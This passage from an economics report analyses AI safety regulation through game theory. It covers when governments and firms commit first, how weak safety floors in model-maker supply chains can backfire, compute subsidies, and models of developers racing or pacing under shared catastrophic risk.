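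A per-unit safety cost is like a negative subsidy, so by the same reasoning it would discourage the home developer from committing early and encourage its foreign rival. This is an inference, but it agrees with the risk-dominance prediction that the developer with the lower per-unit cost will lead. The effect is weaker if the foreign firm starts with much higher costs. If the foreign firm's costs are much lower, Dewit and Leahy find that the order in which the government deters the two firms changes.

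When firms compete on price, the government uses a tax instead. It may raise the tax to make its own firm wait, as before, but it may now also do so to make the foreign firm invest early. If the foreign firm invests early, it invests less than it otherwise would so that it can credibly charge more. The home firm benefits from that higher price.

### When the government also waits

A government can value flexibility too. If it waits until demand is known to set its subsidy, it can match the subsidy to actual conditions, but the firms can then influence the subsidy by investing before it acts.

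Dewit and Leahy find that both firms become much more willing to invest early under such a policy. At moderate uncertainty, the foreign firm invests early and the home firm waits, even though their production costs are equal and only the home firm will get a subsidy. The home firm benefits from waiting because its government will give it more help when demand is strong. If the foreign firm waited, it would be exposed to whatever subsidy its rival received. Investing first lowers the home government's best subsidy as a fraction of the home firm's output.

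This complicates the result from Balboa and colleagues, where the prospect of a subsidy made firms avoid leading. In their game, a leader could still be made to cut its output. In Dewit and Leahy's model, the foreign firm has already made an irreversible investment when the government acts. A developer facing a responsive government therefore has reason to avoid looking like a leader, but it may also have reason to make investments that the government must take as given.

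The longer version also compares late subsidies with a promise not to intervene. The promise is better for the home country if uncertainty is fairly low and investment is cheap, because it removes the firms' reason to invest early just to influence policy. A late subsidy is better when demand is very uncertain.

Safety regulation is closer to pollution policy, which Dewit and Leahy (2004) mention as one use of their theory in *Short-run policy commitment when investment timing is endogenous*. They start with a single firm whose government can't credibly announce a policy far in advance. Without any policy, the firm always waits to invest until it knows demand. If it expects the government to tax or subsidise its output, it may invest early to influence the rate.

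If the tax equals the harm done by the last unit sold, and each further unit does more harm than the one before, a firm that invests early deliberately invests too little in cutting its production costs. This keeps its later output down, so the government charges a lower tax. The tax still makes the firm account for the harm it causes, but it also distorts the firm's investment. Dewit and Leahy warn that officials who look only at the first effect may judge such a policy a success when it has done more harm than good.

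This doesn't happen in two cases. If demand is uncertain enough, the firm prefers to wait, and the policy then achieves the best possible result. If every unit does the same harm, the tax rate doesn't depend on the firm's output, so the firm can't manipulate it. For AI, this favours a charge based on a stable estimate of harm per query over one that the regulator recalculates as a developer grows, provided that harm is roughly proportional to use, which may not be true of rare, large accidents.

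Dewit and Leahy study two firms facing a subsidy that rises with the benefit to customers. Without the subsidy, when uncertainty is low, one firm invests early and the other waits. With it, both invest early even when uncertainty is quite high, because investing together raises the subsidy each receives. So a responsive policy can leave no firm committing first, either because all commit early or because all wait. The distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows, since each has less influence over the policy, so it matters most for small groups of firms like the few companies at the frontier of AI.

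### Which government goes first?

Governments also choose when to act relative to one another. *Flexibility versus commitment in strategic trade policy under uncertainty* (Arvan, 1990) models governments that can set their subsidies either before or after they learn the state of demand. A government that acts early can influence the other country's policy, while one that waits can match its subsidy to demand.

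Exporting and importing countries face the same trade-off. In Wong and Chow's model (*Endogenous Sequencing in Strategic Trade Policy Games Under Uncertainty*, 1997), the importing government always sets its tariff before the exporting government sets its subsidy if demand is fairly certain. Once uncertainty passes a threshold, the importing government sometimes prefers to go second. Wong and Chow offer this as an explanation for countervailing duties, which are tariffs a country imposes in response to a foreign subsidy.

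Which firm leads may have little effect on the order in which the governments act. *Endogenous Timing in Trade Policy Games* (Supasri, 2007) models an importing and an exporting country with one firm each, and finds that the importing government sets its tariff first whichever firm leads. If the exporting country's firm leads, the exporting government again doesn't intervene.

Environmental taxes are closer to safety regulation. *Endogenous Timing in Strategic Environmental Policymaking* (Hattori and Kitamura, 2011) models two countries that each tax the pollution of one exporting firm. When one country raises its tax, some production moves to the other. The other government then has a reason to raise its own tax, because its country has more pollution, and a reason to lower it, because its firm has more profit to gain from expanding. If harm rises slowly with output, the reason to lower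 the tax is stronger, both governments want to lead, and they set their taxes simultaneously. If harm rises quickly, the reason to raise the tax is stronger, and one government leads while the other follows.

Suppose the harm in each country in the quantity example is half the square of its own firm's output, so selling 10 units causes 50 of harm and selling 20 causes 200. If the governments act simultaneously, each sets a tax of about 17.1 per unit and gains about 1,176 after subtracting the harm. If one leads, it sets a tax of about 19.6 and gains 1,178, while the other sets 17.5 and gains 1,219. As with price leadership, both countries benefit from having a leader, but nearly all the benefit goes to the follower, so each government wants the other to go first.

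Hattori and Kitamura find that the less vulnerable country tends to lead. If harm rises slowly in one country and quickly in the other, the only equilibrium can be one in which the less vulnerable country leads. When either country could lead, risk dominance also favours the less vulnerable one in their numerical calculations. If AI policy worked the same way, the first country to charge developers for harm might be one that expected to suffer relatively little of it.

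The order also depends on the type of rule. Hattori and Kitamura expect governments to act simultaneously if they cap emissions instead of taxing them, because a stricter cap in one country makes the other want a looser one. A government planning to cap the use of AI models would then gain nothing by waiting for another country's cap.

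## Does a safety floor make the first developer invest more or less?

The analysis so far has treated safety as a cost that the regulator adds, while developers choose quantities or prices. But developers also choose how safe to make their products. Two recent theoretical models describe this choice in a supply chain, where one company builds a general-purpose AI model and other firms adapt it for particular uses, such as summarising doctors' notes. The company that builds the model moves first, because the other firms can't adapt it until it exists.

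A regulator can set a safety floor for the model maker, for the firms that build applications on its model, or for both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only the application firms can make the product less safe than no rule at all, even though those firms know best how customers will use it.

### A model maker and an application firm

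In its basic form, their game has one model maker and one application firm, and it runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that.
4. The application firm raises the product to its final level of safety and pays for the increase.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms split as agreed.

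If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. The application firm's floor applies to the finished product, so the model maker's contribution counts towards it.

In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. Suppose the model maker adds *g* units of safety and the application firm adds *d*, and the product earns *g* + *d*. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally, the model maker earns

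(*g* + *d*)/2 − *g*²

and the application firm earns

(*g* + *d*)/2 − *d*².

One more unit of safety brings the model maker half a unit of revenue and costs it 2*g*, so it stops at *g* = 0.25. The application firm does the same, which gives the finished product a safety level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.1875.

The application firm adds 0.25 however much the model maker has added. If the model maker added nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the model maker would earn 0.125. So without a floor, the model maker can't pass its share of the work to the application firm.

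### How a weak floor backfires

Suppose the regulator requires the application firm's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but sets no requirement for the model maker. The rule looks harmless because the product already reaches 0.5.

But if the model maker now adds nothing, the application firm must add the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Adding 0.49 costs it about 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays and makes a tiny profit. The model maker then earns 0.245 without spending anything, compared with 0.1875 before, so it cuts its investment from 0.25 to zero. The application firm raises its own from 0.25 to 0.49. Total investment falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the product ends up less safe.

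In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who can then relax their own checks. The floor turns the firms' safety choices into strategic substitutes. The application firm's choice didn't depend on the model maker's before the rule, but under it the application firm must supply whatever safety the model maker leaves out, up to the floor.

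A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. With an equal split, the model maker earns half the floor even if it adds nothing, so it stops investing once the floor is above 0.375. Below that, it keeps investing and the floor changes nothing. A floor of 0.38 cuts the product's safety by 24%. A floor of exactly 0.5 leaves the product as safe as before, but the application firm makes the whole investment and earns no profit.

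Which floors backfire also depends on how the firms split revenue. If the model maker gets 20%, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets 80%, the range starts at about 0.30. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any split that gives each firm a share, some floor below the unregulated level backfires.

The result applies only to weak floors, which Laufer defines in Fast Company Middle East as floors at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. Laufer adds that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. A regulator that wrote current industry practice into law to avoid controversy would be setting a weak floor.

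The calculations so far assume an equal revenue split, but in the game the firms agree on the split after they know the floor. Laufer and colleagues work through the 0.49 case assuming the firms choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The model maker's share rises from 50% to about 88%, each firm adds 0.245, and the application firm earns nothing. The product still falls to 0.49, but the model maker barely cuts its investment.

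By the same formulas, floors below about 0.44 no longer backfire when the firms can renegotiate their split, because the firms do better with one that keeps the model maker investing. The most extreme result, in which the model maker stops investing altogether, therefore depends on a split that the firms can't adjust.

### Floors as a commitment device

A floor on both firms can have the opposite effect. The table keeps the equal split and shows what happens under different rules.

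| Floor on model maker | Floor on finished product | Model maker adds | Application firm adds | Final safety | Model maker earns | Application firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

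With safety floors of 0.5 on the model maker and 1 on the finished product, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more than they would without regulation. Without the floors, they invest too little even to serve their own interests, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue.

The firms could each promise to add 0.5, but once the model maker had done so, the application firm could raise its earnings from 0.25 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. The model maker would then earn 0.125, less than it would have earned without the agreement. It can foresee this, so it adds only 0.25.

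The two floors remove the temptation. Each firm gains because the other has lost some freedom, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who gained by giving up some of his own. Laufer and colleagues prove that this works for any split that gives both firms something. Both firms earn more if the regulator sets the model maker's floor slightly above its unregulated level and raises the finished product's floor by twice as much.

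Floors can also be too strict to help the firms. In the example, with floors of 0.75 and 1.5, both firms earn 0.1875, the same as without regulation. They earn less under stricter floors, and beyond floors of 1 and 2 they would leave the market.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these shared gains may help explain why some companies call for regulation. But each firm also has a reason to want a rule for the other one. In the table, the application firm does best when only the model maker faces a floor, and the model maker does best with a strict floor on the finished product alone. A company's support for regulation is therefore easier to interpret once the company says whom the rule should bind.

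The regulator can also reach a safety level of 1 without regulating the model maker, by setting a strict floor on the finished product. The model maker then has to contribute 0.29, because otherwise the application firm would leave and both would earn nothing. But the application firm makes no profit under this floor, so any extra expense would drive it out.

In a second version of the model, customers also pay for performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases with different floors and revenue splits. Floors backfired when they were just below the safety level the firms would choose without regulation and fell mainly on the application firm. Both firms gained when the floors required roughly equal effort from each. In another example, with one model maker and three application firms, a floor on the application firms alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor on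 the model maker prevented this.

### When application firms compete

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. In that model, several application firms compete on quantity, and they bargain over access fees only after the model maker has invested in safety.

Safety investment here means collecting data and training the model on it. Accidents cost the application firms money through fines or damaged reputations, and more data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the model maker collects *n* units of safety data, counting the model's baseline safety as one unit. This is worth *n*^ρ units to an application firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful than data about the firm's own task. If the firm collects *k* units itself, it has the equivalent of *k* + *n*^ρ. It chooses *k* to minimise its losses from accidents plus the cost of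 its data:

*L*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + *ck*.

*L* is what accidents would cost the firm if it had the equivalent of one unit of data, β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows, and *c* is the price of a unit of data. The firm keeps collecting until one more unit would cost more than it saves, which gives

*k* = max(0, *T* − *n*^ρ), where *T* = (β*L*/*c*)^(1/(1 + β)).

*T* is the firm's target for total safety data. If the model maker contributes less than *T*, the firm adds enough to make up the difference. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

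For example, let *L* be 100, let *c* and β be 1, and let ρ be one half, so that the model maker's contribution is the square root of *n*. The target is then 10. If the model maker cuts back from 64 units to 36, its contribution falls from 8 to 6, and each application firm raises its own from 2 to 4, which keeps the total at 10.

A floor at or below 10 therefore changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak floor gives the model maker an opportunity by forcing the application firm to fill a gap it would otherwise have left. In Tsoy's model, application firms already fill the gap for their own reasons, so the floor gives the model maker no new opportunity.

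A floor above 10 raises the total, because the firms must meet it. The model maker doesn't cut its contribution in response, because that would reduce its fees. It bargains for a fraction of what each firm gains by using the model, and a firm gains less if it has to buy more data to meet the floor.

The floor can even make the model maker invest more. Suppose there are eight application firms, the model maker's subscription fees capture half of each firm's gain, and data costs the model maker a sixth of what it costs the firms. Without a floor, the model maker collects about 113 units of data, which contribute 10.6 to each finished product, so the application firms add nothing. If the regulator requires each finished product to have the equivalent of 11 units, the model maker raises its contribution to exactly 11. If it stayed at 10.6, each of the eight firms would have to buy the missing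 0.4, and half of that expense would come out of the model maker's fees.

A floor on the model maker's contribution doesn't reduce the total either, but it may not raise it. Suppose the model maker pays a quarter of the price that application firms pay for data, so it chooses to contribute 8 and each firm adds 2. If the regulator requires the model maker to contribute 9, each firm adds 1 and the total is still 10.

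Such a rule can still save the industry money. The extra contribution costs the model maker 4.25 and saves the eight firms a total of 8. The model maker wouldn't make it voluntarily, because it would recover only half of the savings, or 4, through its fees. Tsoy finds more generally that the model maker may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. Application firms, by contrast, usually invest more than would be best for the industry, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors.

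Changing who is liable for accidents may also have little effect on investment. In Tsoy's analysis, when a regulator shifts part of the application firms' existing liability to the model maker, investment stays the same because the model maker raises its fees to cover its new liability.

### Why the two models disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring result arises because Laufer and colleagues use quadratic costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly. Laufer and colleagues' model does include bargaining, but the firms agree on the revenue split before the model maker invests.

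Based on the formulas, costs and returns appear to matter most when the application firms are still adding to the model maker's work. In the earlier model, each extra unit of safety costs the application firm more than the last and earns the same revenue, so the firm adds a fixed amount. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of data costs the same and does less good than the last, so the firm adds enough to reach a fixed total. Aiming for a fixed total is enough to make weak floors harmless, with or without competition. The timing of the fee matters once the model maker has exceeded the firms' target. A model maker with a fixed share of revenue might then cut back and let the firms pay for meeting the floor, but in Tsoy's model it would share that expense.

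Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of safety work. Application firms can collect more examples of bad advice or toxic replies at a fairly steady price, which fits Tsoy's assumptions. But as Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East, they can't easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying AI model. If the AI model's developer neglected these vulnerabilities, an application firm might find them very expensive to fix and leave part of the gap unfilled, which makes backfiring a more serious possibility.

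Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits and fines that remove any reason to evade the floor. If application firms could break the rule at little expense, a floor above their target wouldn't reliably raise the total. The model also covers only everyday failures. A catastrophe could harm many people who have no dealings with the firm, and the firm would probably pay for only part of the damage. Its target could then be far too low for society, even if every firm met it.

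### Subsidising one developer

Both supply-chain models have a single model maker, so they leave out competition between rival developers at the frontier. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes such rivals but studies a different policy, changing the price they pay for computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The developers choose at the same time, so none of them moves first.

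A developer's chance of winning the market equals its share of total performance. If one of two developers has twice the other's performance, it wins two times out of three. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, which would wipe out the prize and impose a loss on every developer. Safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises, and a parameter θ measures how much harder.

Suppose performance grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, and so does safety at any given level of performance. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes a disaster more likely when θ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1.

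The subsidy in this model lowers the price of all of a developer's computing power, so the developer can spend the savings on performance as well as safety. When θ is high enough, a small subsidy to one developer makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can barely compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that a large subsidy may not work this way if developers value better performance for its own sake, not only because it helps them win.

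If safety becomes moderately harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidise the developer that gets more performance from its computing power, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on that developer to cut corners. If safety becomes very much harder, a moderate subsidy to any developer does harm.

Supporting the more cautious developer can backfire too. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve is better if the two disagree greatly, but often reduces safety if they disagree only somewhat. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer, because it faces less pressure to cut corners once it is ahead, and the more worried one won't cut corners as much to keep up.

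Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical cases, so the claims describe patterns in the model and are not proofs. As with Brander and Spencer's export subsidy, the government commits first and changes how the developers compete. But a large subsidy makes the subsidised developer a likely winner without making it a leader, because the rival doesn't see that developer's choice before making its own.

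### Where the order of moves comes from

In both supply-chain models, the model maker moves first by assumption, and the firms can't choose when to commit. A floor can therefore change how much safety the first mover commits to, but not which firm moves first.

The backfiring result still depends on the order of moves. If, in the 0.49 example with an equal split, each firm had to fix the amount it would add without seeing the other's choice, the model maker would add 0.25, its best choice whatever the application firm adds. The application firm would also add 0.25, and the floor would have no effect. Without a floor, the model maker earns 0.1875 whether it leads or moves simultaneously. With the floor, it earns 0.245 by leading and 0.1875 by moving simultaneously. The weak floor therefore rewards the model maker for committing first to spending nothing on safety.

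Two rival model makers might compete for that reward, but neither paper models this. Tsoy sketches an extension with several model makers and argues that their fees would fall but no one's safety investment would change. But the extension matches each application firm with a model maker before anyone invests and makes switching costly, so the model makers have little opportunity to win customers by committing to safety before their rivals do.

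## What happens to a developer that slows down first?

A developer can also commit to a pace of development. *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in a journal in 2016, is an early formal model of this choice. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Only one team wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Being careful lowers the risk for everyone but makes a team more likely to lose, so teams give up more safety when winning matters more. Later work, such as *Information Hazards in AI Races*, keeps this trade-off and examines how it depends on what each side knows about its rivals' capability. In the 2016 model, all the teams choose once and simultaneously, so none can slow down first and see whether the others follow.

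### A race between three developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to its customers. Faster capability research brings the end of this period closer but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future value of all of them.

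If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. If two rivals arrive at the same time, arriving a year before them raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%.

Suppose one of three developers considers taking a month longer. The delay lowers its expected payoff by about 0.25% because money that comes later is worth less, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The delay also reduces the risk from its own systems, but those account for only a third of the total risk. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least about 8.3%, which is three times 2.75%. If all three wait together, their odds of winning the prize stay the same, so each loses only the 0.25%.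 A month of delay must therefore improve safety 33 times as much to be worthwhile for racing developers as it would if they decided together.

In the race, the developers put half of their computing power into capability research, reach the second milestone in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the time to the milestone to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. If the rule could delay the milestone by no more than a year, the best outcome would be 30 months and a 47% risk.

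These inputs are unmeasured assumptions about a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into research. Gan then set the value of a head start so that the model would produce that share. The model takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result.

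The direction of the results is more credible than the numbers. If the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, and below about 11.8% developers would not race at the assumed speed, however valuable a head start was. The results also depend on safety research making progress while developers slow down. Without that progress, a longer period would only mean longer exposure to danger, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not make them.

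### One developer's restraint

Suppose one developer binds itself to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses. The last column of the table follows from Gan's formulas. In the race, each developer has a 33% chance of winning the prize.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if a rule binds all three | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
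|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

In each case, one developer's restraint reduces risk by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone.

The restrained developer's rivals also get most of the benefit of its restraint. If it slows to 0.06%, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is now less likely. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, because it faces less danger and weaker competition. The rivals gain much as a price follower gains from the leader's high price, but a price leader, unlike the restrained developer, also does better than in simultaneous play. Milder restraint reduces the developer's expected payoff less, by only 1 or 2% if it slows to 10% and by about 4% if it slows to 5%.

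When one developer slows down, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a head start also raises its chance of winning by more when a competitor is holding back, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that, for a small amount of restraint, the reason to slow down is stronger if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's existing business, where *N* is the number of developers. That threshold is 3 times the existing business with three developers and 15 times with five.

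Every developer wants its rivals to go slower. When the prize is large, speed is a strategic complement, meaning that rivals slow down if a developer does, so it would gain by committing first to going slightly slower than it otherwise would. A small prize makes speed a strategic substitute, and the developer would gain by committing first to going slightly faster, because rivals would slow down in response. In the main case, Gan assumes a prize of exactly three times the business, so a small commitment in either direction has no effect on rivals. Whether a developer prefers to commit first or to follow could therefore depend on how much it expects the winner to gain, which is very hard to estimate.

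A rule that binds all three developers equally removes the disadvantage of going first. They still arrive together, so each keeps its one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and its expected payoff is more than three times what it is in the race. But each developer would still gain by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three would therefore collapse, because by Gan's formulas, a developer that quietly raised its research share from 0.06% to 3.1% while the other two kept to the rule would raise its own expected payoff by about 70%.

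### Safety spending without a speed limit

A regulator might prefer to require safety work without regulating the pace of development. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. Combining the same safety share with a common pace lowers the risk to 4.1%.

The requirement achieves less than it could because the developers respond by racing harder. Their research share rises from 50% to 75%, which is everything left after safety, so nothing goes to customers. Developers would also race harder if safety research improved. If each month of it produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the developers sped up.

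The model probably overstates this response, because it gives developers no income from customers during the race. A real company that turned away all its customers would soon run out of money. But the reason for the response, that required safety spending makes speed less dangerous without making it less rewarding, doesn't depend on that simplification. For the same reason, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers audits and leaves the pace of research to each company, would not slow the race in this model.

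Even when every developer must spend the same share on safety, one that slows down alone still loses ground. Gan describes one way to remove that loss besides a common speed limit, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. All developers would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also raise the risk for that shared frontier, so each would take the full risk into account. In the model, they then slow to the common pace without a speed limit, and the order in which they act no longer matters. Actual publication would fall well short of this because developers could delay it or keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also read whatever was published.

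### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two developers change speed at any moment, so each can react to the other. Their model has a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a developer's capability can rise at full speed. A disaster that would end both developers' profits is possible only when the more capable developer is above the threshold.

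Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing strategy, a developer that is behind catches up at full speed, while the one ahead may slow down and wait. Once they are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

Whether either strategy is an equilibrium depends on how the risk compares with the profit a developer gives up by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each unit of a developer's own capability raises its profit growth by 2, each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both developers pace, each gives up profit growth of (2 − 1) × ½, or 0.5. If one slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 2 × ½, or 1, because its rival's progress still lowers its profit growth by the same amount.

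| Risk per unit of time from racing | Equilibrium between these two strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Suppose the risk is 0.9 and one developer is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold. Whether it gains by slowing down first depends on what its rival does after catching up. If both developers race, the leader earns 0.3448 in units of its initial profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than if both race. If the rival also slows down after catching up, it earns about 0.370, or 7% more than if both race.

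In the middle range, a common rule needs to do less than in Gan's model, because both developers already prefer joint pacing to joint racing, and each will pace if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh show that developers can support this expectation by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. This works whenever both earn more from joint pacing than from joint racing, as long as the risk isn't so high that the threat stops being believable. A regulator that persuaded each developer that the other would slow down might not need heavy penalties.

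Below the middle range, a rule would have to work against both developers' interests, because each earns more when both race. The model includes only their profits, though, and the public might still want a slower pace to avoid harms the firms don't bear. Above that range, a developer earns more by slowing down even if its rival always races, so there is no penalty for going first that a rule could remove.

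Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, assuming the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. A risk of 0.45 would then lead to pacing instead of racing. Public funding for safety research could therefore make a developer more willing to slow down first, even without a rule about speed. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, where developers offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. One reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's developers can stay at the threshold and face no risk at all, so a faster-rising threshold reduces what they give up by pacing. It is unknown whether any real level of capability is that safe.

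### Progress that rivals can't see yet

The threat to resume racing works only if each developer notices when the other speeds up. AI companies usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model only after its developer deploys it.

With the same numbers and a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to each developer. If one developer starts racing and its rival notices immediately, both race and the developer that cheated earns only 0.345. If the rival responds after a delay of 0.3 units of time, cheating earns about 0.382. If the delay is longer than about 0.61, cheating earns more than pacing and the agreement fails, because by the time the rival responds, the cheating developer has built a lead that the rival can't close. The delay stops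 mattering only when the risk is high enough that a developer would pace regardless.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from binding themselves to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses frontier models. A developer could make this commitment first without slowing down while it waits for its rival. It would give up the chance to build a hidden lead, which would make its promise to keep pace easier to believe.

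### Who would welcome a common rule?

Developers that expect to lose by slowing down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

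In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so leaving the race doesn't protect it, and it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, modeling when firms choose to invest under uncertainty, and calls the range of conditions where firms race despite the negative expected value the "suicide region".

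Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms in that position may call for industry-wide rules partly out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This could explain why some executives ask for rules while spending heavily to win the race. As with safety floors, though, each firm would do best under a rule that bound only its rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about going first. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Speed is therefore a strategic complement in their model, as it is in Gan's when the prize is large. A firm in this situation would want to commit first but lacks a way to make the commitment convincing. A regulator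 could provide one by making a voluntary promise legally enforceable, without setting the pace itself.

Limiting resources is less reliable. Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources let each of them spend more on safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could delay AGI but raise the chance of catastrophe. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because a government that slowed down first in this way could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

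A common rule may also work for years and then fail just before a breakthrough, when it matters most. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verifying what each side is researching slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final stage.

Slowing down first can also benefit a developer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy a risky AI product. If being first is a large advantage, they deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from what happens to its rival's product. Fewer firms then enter the market than would maximise their joint profit. In that case, a rule that delays everyone could make things worse, because somebody has to deploy the technology before anyone can learn from it.

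### Promises that depend on the rival's promise

So far, a developer has had to choose between slowing down alone and waiting for a rule that binds everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) studies a third option, a commitment that takes effect only if the rival makes it too.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers race through about 100 steps to a large prize. At each step, a careful developer pays for safety precautions and moves at a speed of 1, while one that cuts corners pays nothing and moves faster. If a developer wins by cutting corners, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Suppose cutting corners gives a speed of 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With their values for the other parameters, the average payoffs per step are as follows.

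| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 51, B 51 | A 0.6, B 76.2 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 76.2, B 0.6 | A 38.5, B 38.5 |

At this speed, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. A developer that is careful alone loses the race and gets almost nothing. Below that range, both developers are better off cutting corners, and above it the model predicts that they will be careful without any intervention.

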